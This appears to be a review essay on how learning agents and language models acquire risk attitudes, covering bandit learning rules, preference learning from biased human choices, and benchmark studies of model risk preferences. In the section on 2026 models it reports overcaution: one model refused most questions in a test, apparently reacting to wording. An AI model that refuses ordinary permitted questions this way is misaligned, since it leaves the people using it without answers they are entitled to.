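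Other learning rules build in risk aversion more directly. An agent that learns faster from bad surprises than from good ones, for instance, will underestimate a risky arm however often it tries that arm. *Learning and risk aversion* (Oyarzun and Sarin, 2013) characterises the rules that, in expectation, make the safest actions more likely at each step, and gives conditions under which learners converge to the choices of a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser.

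### Two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan's first proposed correction divides each payoff by the square root of the algorithm's probability of choosing that arm, before averaging. With ε at 10%, this multiplies a payoff from the currently preferred arm by 1.03 and one from the other arm by 4.47. When the running total is below zero, it still moves rarely, but now in much bigger steps, so it spreads equally fast on both sides of zero and spends equal time on each.

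The correction needs the square root of the probability. Statisticians usually remove sampling bias by dividing by the probability itself, but in the simulations this made the algorithm risk-seeking, even though it gives an unbiased estimate of the arm's mean. By the random-walk argument, the steps below zero are now so large that the total travels further there, so it must spend less time there. With ε at 10%, the risky arm would be ahead 81% of the time, compared with 19% originally.

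The theorem for this correction has a misprint in both the 2022 and the 2026 versions. It sets the exploration rate to t^(1/2 + κ), with κ between 0 and 1/2. That rate exceeds 1 from the second round on, so it can't be a probability. The appendix of the 2022 version has t^(−1/2 + κ), and the simulations use t^(−0.49), so the theorem is missing a minus sign. The corrected condition requires a lot of exploration. A rate of t^(−0.49) produces about 65 random choices in the first 1,000 rounds, compared with seven or eight under 1/t.

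The proof covers only two arms with a mean reward of zero, one of them safe. In simulations, the correction also worked for two risky arms with a mean reward of 0.5. It failed with the 1/t schedule, and it failed when Haupt and Narayanan added a third arm that always gave a reward of −1, so it isn't ready for most real tasks.

Their second correction adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average:

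score = average payoff + ρ × √(log t / number of times chosen)

This is the idea behind the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method for bandits. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the risky arm has an average of −0.5 from 10 draws, and the safe arm has an average of 0 from 990. With ρ = 2, the risky arm gets a bonus of 1.66 and the safe arm gets 0.17, so their scores are 1.16 and 0.17. The algorithm therefore tries the risky arm again, and an unlucky start does not make it avoid that arm permanently.

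With a large enough ρ, this algorithm is risk-neutral for any number of equally good arms. In the simulations, a ρ of 2 was enough, while 0.02 left the algorithm risk-averse. A large ρ also makes the algorithm draw bad arms more often, which matters when a bad draw means a crashed robot or an unpaid loan. The bonus is the better default of the two methods because it isn't limited to two arms.

### A nominally neutral deep agent

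Some older evidence suggests the same tendency in neural networks. In the 2021 paper on free energy, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks with memory on a long series of two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 rounds. One arm gave a fixed payoff, and the other gave a payoff that varied randomly around a mean. The fixed payoff and the mean both changed from one bandit to the next. This training, called meta-learning, taught the networks how to learn about a new bandit. A parameter β set their attitude to risk, and β = 0 was meant to make them risk-neutral.

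In the twentieth round, a risk-neutral agent should be indifferent when the fixed payoff equals the varying arm's mean, but the agent with β = 0 leaned slightly towards the fixed payoff. Delétang and colleagues attributed this to noisy exploration during training, but they didn't test that explanation. The hot stove effect could produce the same result without any flaw in training, because some agents will have given up on the varying arm by then after a few poor draws. One could distinguish the two explanations by computing the optimal strategy for these bandits and checking whether it also leans towards the fixed payoff.

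In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) described ordinary meta-learning as a way to produce agents that make the best use of uncertain information, and called such agents risk-neutral. They meant that the agents value an option by its expected payoff, whereas Haupt and Narayanan call an agent risk-neutral if it chooses equally good arms equally often. Denrell's 2007 result implies that an agent can meet the first definition but not the second.

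Grau-Moya and colleagues then produced real risk preferences by changing the training experience. For example, a learner becomes risk-seeking if another agent in the training environment anticipates its plans and makes them more likely to succeed. The learner is still trained to maximize expected return, but it remains risk-seeking in new situations where no other agent helps it.

### Telling learned avoidance from a preference

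A test for risk aversion works better if the risky arm has the higher mean, because an agent with no risk preference may pick either arm when the means are equal. For example, the risky arm might pay +1.5 or −1 with equal odds, for a mean of 0.25, while the safe arm pays 0. A CPT agent with the standard parameters and a reference point of 0 refuses this gamble, since it accepts an even chance of losing 1 only if the possible gain is at least about 2.74. About three quarters of the learners in the first example will also eventually abandon the risky arm, although they have no risk preference. An experimenter who sees only their choices can't tell these learners from the CPT agent.

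One way to distinguish these learners from a CPT agent is to force them to sample. The experimenter makes the agent draw the risky arm 100 times, regardless of the results, before letting it choose. About 98% of the learners will then have a non-negative average and choose the risky arm, while the CPT agent will still avoid it. Something similar often happens to people. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary by Denrell, points out that friends and bosses get people to try things they would otherwise avoid, which removes the bias.

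The same summary cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin as evidence for the effect in managers. Executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. But those experiences might also have changed what the executives wanted, or taught them something true about debt. Only a test that gives the cautious managers new experience could distinguish between these explanations.

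Alternatively, the experimenter can show the agent what the risky arm would have paid in every round in which it chose the safe one. The agent then keeps learning about the risky arm even after a bad draw, and after 100 rounds the learners are in the same position as after forced sampling. Denrell's 2007 model implies that seeing forgone payoffs increases risk-taking, and he notes that experiments have found the same effect.

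This test is reliable only when a choice doesn't affect later options. In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love told people the payoffs of options they hadn't chosen, in a task where the option with the better immediate reward was worse in the long run. This information made their choices much worse because it drew attention to the short-term reward. An agent could change its behaviour in such a task for reasons unrelated to risk.

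The third test removes learning by giving the agent the true odds. The experimenter can state them in a language model's prompt, or replace a Q-learning agent's estimates with the arms' true means. If the agent now takes the gamble, its earlier avoidance came from its data. If it still refuses, the cause is its objective, policy or circumstances. The experimenter should therefore also check that a loss can't end the task, since an agent close to ruin may have good reason to play safe.

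## How do human risk biases enter rewards learned from demonstrations and choices?

An agent can also pick up an attitude to risk from people. Designers who can't write down a suitable reward function often let the agent learn from human behaviour instead, either from demonstrations, such as recorded driving, or from choices between pairs of options. If the people it learns from weigh losses and probabilities as prospect theory describes, that will affect the agent, but how depends on what it learns.

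In imitation learning, a program learns to do what people do in each situation, so it copies their biases along with their skills. If the people it learns from refuse a particular bet, it will refuse it too. Reward inference instead looks for a reward function that would explain what people did, and then trains an agent to maximise it. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when the data are demonstrations, and preference learning when they are choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write that the usual reasons for inferring a reward are that the agent may have to outperform the people it learned from, work in new environments or be interpretable.

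Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard assumption is that they maximise expected reward, with some random error. This does not allow for a person overweighting small probabilities, so the learning algorithm attributes the resulting caution to her reward function instead.

### A refused bet becomes a large penalty

The usual choice model is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

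P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [V(A) − V(B)]))

where V is an option's expected reward and β sets how consistent the person is. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she nearly always takes the option with the higher V. The program looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. (Developers of language models use the same formula to learn from people's ratings.)

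Suppose a person with the standard prospect-theory parameters and a reference point of zero can take an even chance of winning 250 or losing 100. The bet is worth 75 on average, but she refuses it, because she wants a prize of at least 274. The program counts gains at face value and refusal as zero, and it has to find the penalty L for losing 100. Her refusal is the more likely choice only if

0.5 × 250 − 0.5 × L < 0

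so L must be above 250. If the data contained nothing but refusals, the best fit would push L up without limit. With enough choices at other prizes, the program finds that she accepts about half the time when the prize is 274, and it settles on L = 274.

This reward predicts her choices well as long as the odds are even. The table shows what happens when the same loss becomes unlikely or almost certain:

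| Chance of losing 100 | Smallest prize acceptable under the fitted reward | Smallest prize she accepts | Penalty implied by her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 27 | 513 |
| 50% | 274 | 274 | 274 |
| 95% | 5,206 | 2,092 | 110 |

An agent that maximises the fitted reward on her behalf would take a 5% risk of losing 100 for a prize of 20, which she would refuse. If the chance of losing 100 were 95%, the agent would turn down a gamble with a prize of 3,000, which she would accept. The agent also doesn't behave as she would without her biases. If money is worth its face value to her, the break-even prizes are about 5, 100 and 1,900 for loss probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%, and the agent requires 2.74 times as much in each case.

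A more flexible curve for gains doesn't help. If the program is given the standard curve she uses to value gains, its predicted thresholds move further from hers, to about 10 and 7,800. The errors arise because the program treats her decision weights as probabilities.

### Fitting the bias along with the reward

One remedy is to keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the expected reward V with a CPT value. The program then estimates CPT's value curve and weighting function together with the reward. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians.

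The robot had seven possible moves, such as slowing down or turning left. For each scene and move, the program ran 50 simulations in which the pedestrians reacted differently, and it summarised every run by five features, including progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of the features, with the largest weights on progress (+0.30) and collisions (−0.25). Simulated users then compared pairs of moves. One user maximised expected reward and two had CPT preferences:

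| CPT user | Exponent | λ | γ for gains | γ for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Strongly biased | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Tung and colleagues trained one learner that assumed users maximise expected reward and another that assumed they follow CPT. They scored each by its regret in new scenes, meaning how much worse its move was than the one the user would have chosen. The expected-reward learner had lower regret when the user maximised expected reward, because the CPT learner had to estimate extra parameters that brought no benefit. For both CPT users, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-reward learner's regret stayed higher. They report the results as learning curves averaged over five random seeds.

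No people took part, and the CPT learner had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of formula that generated the choices. The experiment also doesn't show which part of CPT mattered. The expected-reward learner lacked a curved value function, loss aversion and probability weighting, and the absence of any of these could explain its higher regret. We also can't tell from regret whether the reward it learned was wrong. Even with the true weights on progress and collisions, it could pick different moves from the user because it would combine those weights with undistorted probabilities.

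The standard user is also somewhat more biased than the name suggests, because Tung and colleagues used a different weighting formula, w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^γ), with the values of γ that Tversky and Kahneman had fitted to their own formula. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.079, compared with 0.055 under Tversky and Kahneman's formula.

### Learning from drivers

Most evidence from real people comes from driving. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017), ten people played a driving game. In an extended version, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), ten drivers had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it.

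Unlike prospect theory, their model assumes that a driver considers a set of probability distributions for what the other car might do, and judges each plan by its average cost under the worst of them. A driver is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true distribution, and prepares for the worst case if it contains every possible distribution. The program infers this set from her driving, and the extended version can also infer the costs she assigns to outcomes at the same time.

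Sets of probabilities suit situations in which nobody knows the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic 1961 example, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. No single guess about the unknown urn fits both preferences, whatever the utility function, but a set of guesses can. Singh and colleagues could reproduce driving styles from risk-neutral to highly risk-averse with about a minute of training data from each participant. Their model predicted the drivers better than a risk-neutral one, especially when a collision was possible. However, it has no reference point, and its range from neutral to worst-case excludes the risk-seeking that prospect theory predicts among losses.

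*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) stays closer to prospect theory. It assumes that an agent learns by a rule like that of Shen and colleagues, which applies a nonlinear function to prediction errors, and infers the agent's risk preferences from its behavior. The paper demonstrates the method on a grid world and on a model of ride-sharing built from real data. Singh and colleagues object that the designer must choose the form of the nonlinear function in advance and that the method must solve the whole task again at every step of the fitting.

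Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, fitted CPT to recorded traffic. They studied a roundabout entrance without a stop sign, where a driver could merge in front of an approaching car or wait. Merging is a gamble because the other car may not yield. They kept the reward separate from the bias by learning them from different data. They first used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how drivers value speed, smoothness and distance from other cars, from stretches of road where drivers did not face this choice. They then fitted the CPT parameters to 67 encounters at the entrance, and found an exponent of 0.98 for the value curve and a probability-weighting parameter γ of 0.67, fairly close to the standard 0.61.

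The CPT model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a simple rule based on which car would arrive first. A neural network reached 97% when moments from the same encounters appeared in both its training and test data, but only 65% on encounters that were not in its training data.

These figures don't show that drivers distort probabilities, because Sun and colleagues did not test the same model without the weighting. They also calculated the other car's chance of yielding from the two arrival times without observing what drivers believed, so the fitted γ may partly correct a poor estimate of that chance. The printed formula appears to swap the decision weights for yielding and not yielding, and if the program did the same, γ would have a different meaning. The model has no λ because it treats every outcome as a gain. The success rates are exactly what 21 and 18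 correct answers out of 22 would give (or the same multiple of each), so the difference may come from only a few cases.

### A robot that expects caution

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a CPT model of their human partners. The robots used the model to predict what people would do, and didn't have to share their preferences. The paper compared this model with the standard one, in which people try to maximise expected reward but make random errors.

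In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people stopped when the light had a 95% chance of turning red. Most also stopped when the chance was 5%, even though accelerating then had the higher expected reward. The two models fitted equally well at 95%, but the CPT model fitted much better at 5%.

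A second task involved stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual choices by the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where lower is better. The result was −8.7 for the CPT model and −1.3 for the standard model. Ten people then built towers with a real arm and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. With the CPT model, the arm reached for the wrong cup less often, and the human-robot pairs finished sooner.

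The accuracy scores are weaker evidence than they look. The standard model can never assign the option with the lower mean more than a 50% chance, so it was bound to predict poorly when most people chose that option. The CPT model has enough free parameters to match almost any split of choices, and in the cup study the researchers scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them.

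The cup results also don't support the standard parameters. Under those parameters, a 20% chance of 105 points is worth as much as a sure 23 points, so the model would predict that people choose the unstable tower. People may have underweighted the unlikely win because they learned the odds from experience. The online group saw five videos of the unstable tower, one of them successful, and the lab group had ten practice rounds. The laboratory test still shows that a robot works better with people when it predicts their caution correctly, whatever causes it.

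### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

All these methods assume in advance what kinds of bias people may have. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's biases cannot be inferred from behavior without further assumptions, even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The program sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. The refused bet, for example, is compatible with each of these accounts:

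- She weighs the odds correctly, but losing 100 is as bad for her as winning 274 is good.
- Money is worth its face value to her, but she exaggerates losses and distorts probabilities.
- She wants to lose money and consistently picks the wrong option.

The mistake could be serious. Whatever the agent does, there is some compatible reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible behaviour is at least half the largest shortfall across all behaviours and reward functions.

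Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour also describes it, so no pair can be much shorter than that description, and some absurd pairs are hardly any longer. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that always goes for the immediate reward. A realistic pair would also have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, which probably makes it longer, though they argue for this last step without proving it. Simplicity also can't rule out the explanation that the person wants to lose money, because adding a minus sign to both the planner and the reward barely changes the length.

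People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope a few will be enough.

### What extra assumptions can do

If the designer assumes that the reward depends only on the outcome, varying the odds rules out some explanations. To fit the woman's choices at 5%, 50% and 95% with penalties alone, the program would need penalties of 513, 274 and 110 for the same loss (last column of the earlier table). One weighting function fits all three choices, but no single penalty does. This check requires comparisons at more than one level of risk.

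Varying the odds can't separate loss aversion from the reward in the same way. If the curve is straight on each side of the reference point, someone with λ = 2.25 makes the same choices as someone with λ = 1 who finds every loss 2.25 times as bad. To tell them apart, the designer needs separate evidence of how bad the loss is. For example, she could ask people to trade the loss against other things when nothing is uncertain, and count any extra reluctance under risk as bias. But treating the riskless answer as the true one is a normative assumption, and Oprea's experiments suggest that people's valuations can be distorted even without risk.

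Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with as few assumptions as they could. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that what the person wants in some of the tasks is already known or that the person is close to optimal.

They used a neural network as the planner and tested it on 12 simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some demonstrators planned optimally, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged the odds of slipping. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The table gives the reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum:

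| How the program modelled the planner | Average, all 12 | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Network, assumed to make random errors | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Network, started near optimal and then adjusted | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Exact planning formula, near-optimal behaviour assumed | 71.9 | 98.1 |

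On average, learning a demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. When the program started from a random planner instead of a near-optimal one, it earned only 2.6%, as expected from the impossibility result. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. Their conclusion holds for demonstrators who made no random errors. For these, the exact formula earned between 87.5% and 98.9%, even though its assumption was wrong for most of them. When demonstrators made random errors, the formula earned as little as 8.7%, and over all 12 demonstrators together, it did worse than either learned planner. None of the demonstrators had prospect-theory preferences.

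A bias can even make a person's rewards easier to infer if the program has a correct model of it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and had a program infer their rewards using the correct model of each bias. In one test, a driver had to merge between two cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four possible rewards, so the program could infer almost nothing about which one she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake, but only if she cared a lot about speed, so the program could use whether she swerved to infer something about her preferences.

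In 20 randomly generated tasks, every kind of bias except the one modelled on prospect theory made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. The prospect theory bias applied a logarithmic curve to each reward and gave losses extra weight, but didn't change the probabilities. The most informative bias was optimism, which exaggerates the chances of good outcomes. Since prospect theory's weighting function also exaggerates the chances of unlikely gains, a full CPT model might do better than this version.

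When the program modelled biased people as rational apart from random errors, its estimates of their rewards could be worse than its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias was often enough, even at the wrong strength. This is somewhat encouraging for a designer who knows that people overweight rare losses but not by how much, although Chan and colleagues ran all of these tests on simulated people, whose true rewards they knew.

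## Does training on human feedback give language models human risk attitudes?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions, using example answers and human feedback. To give this feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer the raters prefer.

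Post-training can make a language model more cautious, but researchers have not isolated the influence of human raters, so it is unclear whether models learn this caution from them. Many finished models turn down fair bets, as most people do, but several of the newest usually pick the option with the higher average payoff.

### Where a risk attitude could come from

Pretraining text is one possible source of human risk attitudes in language models. It contains gamblers' stories, investment advice and a large literature on prospect theory, so a model may reproduce these attitudes before any training on human feedback.

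Raters could add to this. Suppose someone asks whether to put all their savings into one company's shares, and raters prefer the answer that warns against it. After many such comparisons, the model will tend to advise caution. If the raters weigh losses and odds as prospect theory describes, it may learn that too, although a reward fitted to biased choices can misrepresent the people who made them. (Some developers build prospect theory's curve into the training formula itself, which is a different matter.)

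Caution can also come from a model's values. A model trained to avoid harm may refuse to gamble with a pension fund because a loss would hurt the pensioners, even if it weighs the odds correctly.

The fourfold pattern can help separate these explanations, because people seek risk in two of its four cases, while a model that is merely cautious should gamble less in all of them. Many of the recent tests use only even odds, which can't separate the explanations.

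### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure a model's risk attitude is to ask the model about it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as investors. They also gave each model an imaginary $10 and asked how much it would stake on a coin flip that would double the stake or lose it. Each model's average stake fell between $0.71 and the full $10, and models that described themselves as risk-loving staked more.

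These stakes are hard to interpret because the flip is fair. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between stakes, while an agent with a concave utility, or with the standard prospect-theory parameters, should stake nothing. The amount a model stakes shows roughly how willing it is to gamble, but one can't derive a utility curve or λ from it.

Other tests measure a model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as much as a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The tokens were points with no stated value. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average certainty equivalent of 7.57, close to the 7.5 given by the standard prospect-theory formula. A more strongly curved utility function or general caution could produce the same number, so the match is weak evidence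 about the cause.

With more varied gambles, researchers can fit the parameters of prospect theory. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, did this for two small models that played the parts of 400 invented people. They found a λ of about 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1.03 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, compared with the standard 2.25. Llama's exponents were about 1.22 for gains and 1.12 for losses. Exponents above 1 bend the curve the opposite way from prospect theory's.

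These figures should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the prompt stated each gamble's expected value, and a model that simply compared the sure amounts with that number would produce parameters close to 1, as OLMo did. Second, the printed formula compares the model's certainty equivalent, which is in money, with a subjective value that Liu and colleagues never convert back into money. For the earlier 5% chance of winning 100, the certainty equivalent is 10 and the subjective value is 7.6. If the program made the same comparison, the fitted parameters don't mean the same thing as Tversky and Kahneman's.

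### Memory, wording and talk

A model can also answer well-known problems from memory. The choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 appears in many textbooks alongside the answer most people give, so a model can reproduce that answer without having any general attitude to risk. Using randomly generated amounts and odds makes this less likely.

Models can copy risk attitudes they have just read about. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) estimated GPT-4o's loss aversion, λ, from coin flips that won $6 or lost various amounts. λ was 1.09 with no paper in the prompt. It rose to 1.79 when the prompt contained the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports strong loss aversion. It was 1.04 when the prompt contained the abstract of a reanalysis that found almost no loss aversion.

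The prompt told the model to use only the information supplied, so some of this could be the model following that instruction. Another of their experiments had no such instruction. Its prompt described a fictitious study in which people were either loss averse or gain seeking. GPT-4o's λ was about 1.24 after the loss-averse description and 1.07 after the gain-seeking one, and Qwen2.5-72B's was 1.74 and 0.93. Changing the study's size from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference. This shows copying from a prompt, which makes copying from pretraining text plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

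Wording and layout also affect the preferences models express. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports that a model could value an option differently if the option was moved to another position or if a third option was added that was clearly worse than one of the others. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the certainty equivalent of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, changed by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts. The certainty equivalents of the other three leading models in that test varied by less than 0.2 tokens under any change of format or order.

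What a model writes about risk can differ from how it chooses. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama to classify the 400 invented people, it labelled 44% of the men risk-loving but only 4% of the women. But when it responded to the gambles as those same people, λ was 0.52 for the men and 0.49 for the women, and the exponents were nearly identical. Choices in an imaginary lottery may also be a poor guide to what a model does as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that stated preferences correlate only weakly with agents' behaviour.

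### Tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether training for good behaviour changes a model's attitude to risk. They started with a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that the company OpenPipe had already optimised. Using a public set of questions with good and bad answers, they fine-tuned three copies on about 60 questions each, one copy for each of three goals, and a fourth copy on all 180. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer is a refusal.

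| Version | Self-description | Average stake out of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | mixed | $6.98 |
| Harmless | always risk-neutral | $5.00 |
| Helpful | nearly always risk-neutral | $4.98 |
| Honest | mostly risk-neutral or risk-averse | below $4.98 |
| All three | about 98% risk-averse | $1.82 |

(The paper describes the untuned model as mostly risk-neutral in one place and mostly risk-loving in another.)

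The copy tuned for all three goals was also more cautious than the untuned model when dividing money between an American share index fund and Treasury notes. Given average returns from recessions, it put 4% into shares, while the untuned model put in 43%. Given returns from other periods, the tuned copy put in 35% and the untuned model 54%.

Ouyang and colleagues then told each model to be risk-loving or risk-averse before asking about the stake. The untuned model staked the most under every instruction, and the copy tuned for all three goals staked the least, even when told to be risk-loving. The researchers conclude that a prompt can't easily override the caution. Their comparison shows that the models still differed when given the same instruction, but the tuned copy may have staked much more when told to be risk-loving than it did with no instruction. Measuring the instruction's effect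 requires comparing that copy's stakes with and without it.

Because the copies began from the same model, the experiment is good evidence that this tuning changed their answers. It is less clear which part of the tuning caused the change, because there was no control copy tuned on unrelated questions, and the most cautious copy was tuned on three times as many examples as the others. The effect also varied with how much money the model had. Compared with the untuned model, the most cautious copy staked 52 percentage points less of its money when it had $10, but only 23 points less with $100 and 25 points less with $500.

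Ouyang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and no raters compared the model's answers during training, so the experiment also doesn't test human feedback in the usual sense. They suggest that the reward function used in alignment training may favour safe actions, but supervised fine-tuning has no reward function.

A later version, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), covers 50 models and reports that a 10% higher ethics score reduces appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Ouyang and colleagues describe the effect as causal. Comparing models before and after a particular kind of tuning can support that claim for that kind of tuning, but a correlation across finished models is weaker evidence, because models with higher ethics scores may also differ in size, training data and developer.

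### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared two small base models with the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. They used a 13-item financial-planning questionnaire, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks, and prompts with a neutral, bold or cautious tone. They also recorded the models' choices between randomly generated lotteries and looked for a utility function that could predict those choices.

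| Model | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Cautious prompt | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |

With a neutral prompt, the tuned versions scored only two to four points lower, and all four models fell into the questionnaire's "average" category. Tuning had a much larger effect on how the models responded to instructions. The gap between scores under the bold and cautious prompts grew from 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. So post-training does not necessarily make a model's caution resistant to prompts, although Ouyang and colleagues' experiment might suggest that it does.

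The tuned models' lottery choices were also easier to predict, but they didn't look especially human. Wang and colleagues included prospect theory's gain-loss curve among the candidates, and it was not the best fit for any model. This only partly tested prospect theory, since every candidate used undistorted probabilities.

These pairs show the effect of a developer's whole post-training, including training on example answers as well as any feedback. Wang and colleagues list two other models as trained on human feedback, but one is a mathematics model and the other learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The best utility functions predicted 74% and 60% of their choices. We can learn little from either result about the influence of raters.

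### What the 2026 models do

Recent measurements don't suggest that models are becoming steadily more human-like. In the 20-token test by Mikaelson and colleagues, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's mean is 10, but a model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 and accepts a sure 10 switches at about 9.5, so GPT-5.6 was in effect risk-neutral. Its answers also barely changed with the wording. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more consistent because they calculate the expected value and act on it.

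Their analysis of the models' written explanations partly supports this. They examined 13,538 cases in which older and newer models chose the option with the lower mean. Most of the models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and it was rarely wrong. Older models often identified the option with the higher mean but gave more weight to details of the scenario. Newer ones were more likely to ignore the scenario altogether. However, these explanations may not reveal how a model reached its choice.

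Even GPT-5.6 became risk-averse at high stakes. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble fell from roughly the gamble's mean to about 8% below it as the mean rose from $10 to $10 million. The gap below the mean grew from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. People also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise. The models could have copied this pattern from text or learned during post-training that important decisions call for care, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

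Some models were also more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a human, while GPT-5.6 gave the same answer in both cases. Such a difference could reflect the model's guess about what the person would want rather than its own attitude to risk.

Opus 5 gives the clearest example of caution that may come from values. In one scenario, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It recognised that the gamble would give it more independence, with an average of 45 decisions, but chose the guaranteed 14. Its explanation was that human oversight catches its errors and that it didn't value independence for its own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the choice isn't risk aversion, because the model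 wasn't trying to increase the number of decisions it made without review.

Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In the same scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The researchers think this suggests it was reacting to the wording rather than the decision.

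Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, fitted prospect theory to the choices of nine post-trained models. It fitted better than the alternatives for eight of them, but the loss-aversion coefficient λ was between 0.88 and 1.59, so loss aversion was weak or absent and the good fit doesn't make these models human-like. Much of prospect theory's advantage came from small departures from expected value, including a preference for the sure option when both options had the same mean. No formula fitted the ninth model, Llama 4 Maverick, well.

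However, eight of the same nine models rated gains as feeling more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion, when they rated each outcome separately. When the two models that Marks and Vollberg tested further rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, and the bias towards gains disappeared or reversed. An experimenter who relied only on ratings could therefore draw opposite conclusions depending on the format.

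By contrast, Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk averse. They described each option as an investment with an expected return and a standard deviation. The model had to answer with a single token (a unit of text, such as a letter), so it could not write out calculations. The investment language may also have evoked ordinary financial advice. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older OpenAI models were likewise more risk averse when they had to answer without reasoning first.

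### Changing the attitude on purpose

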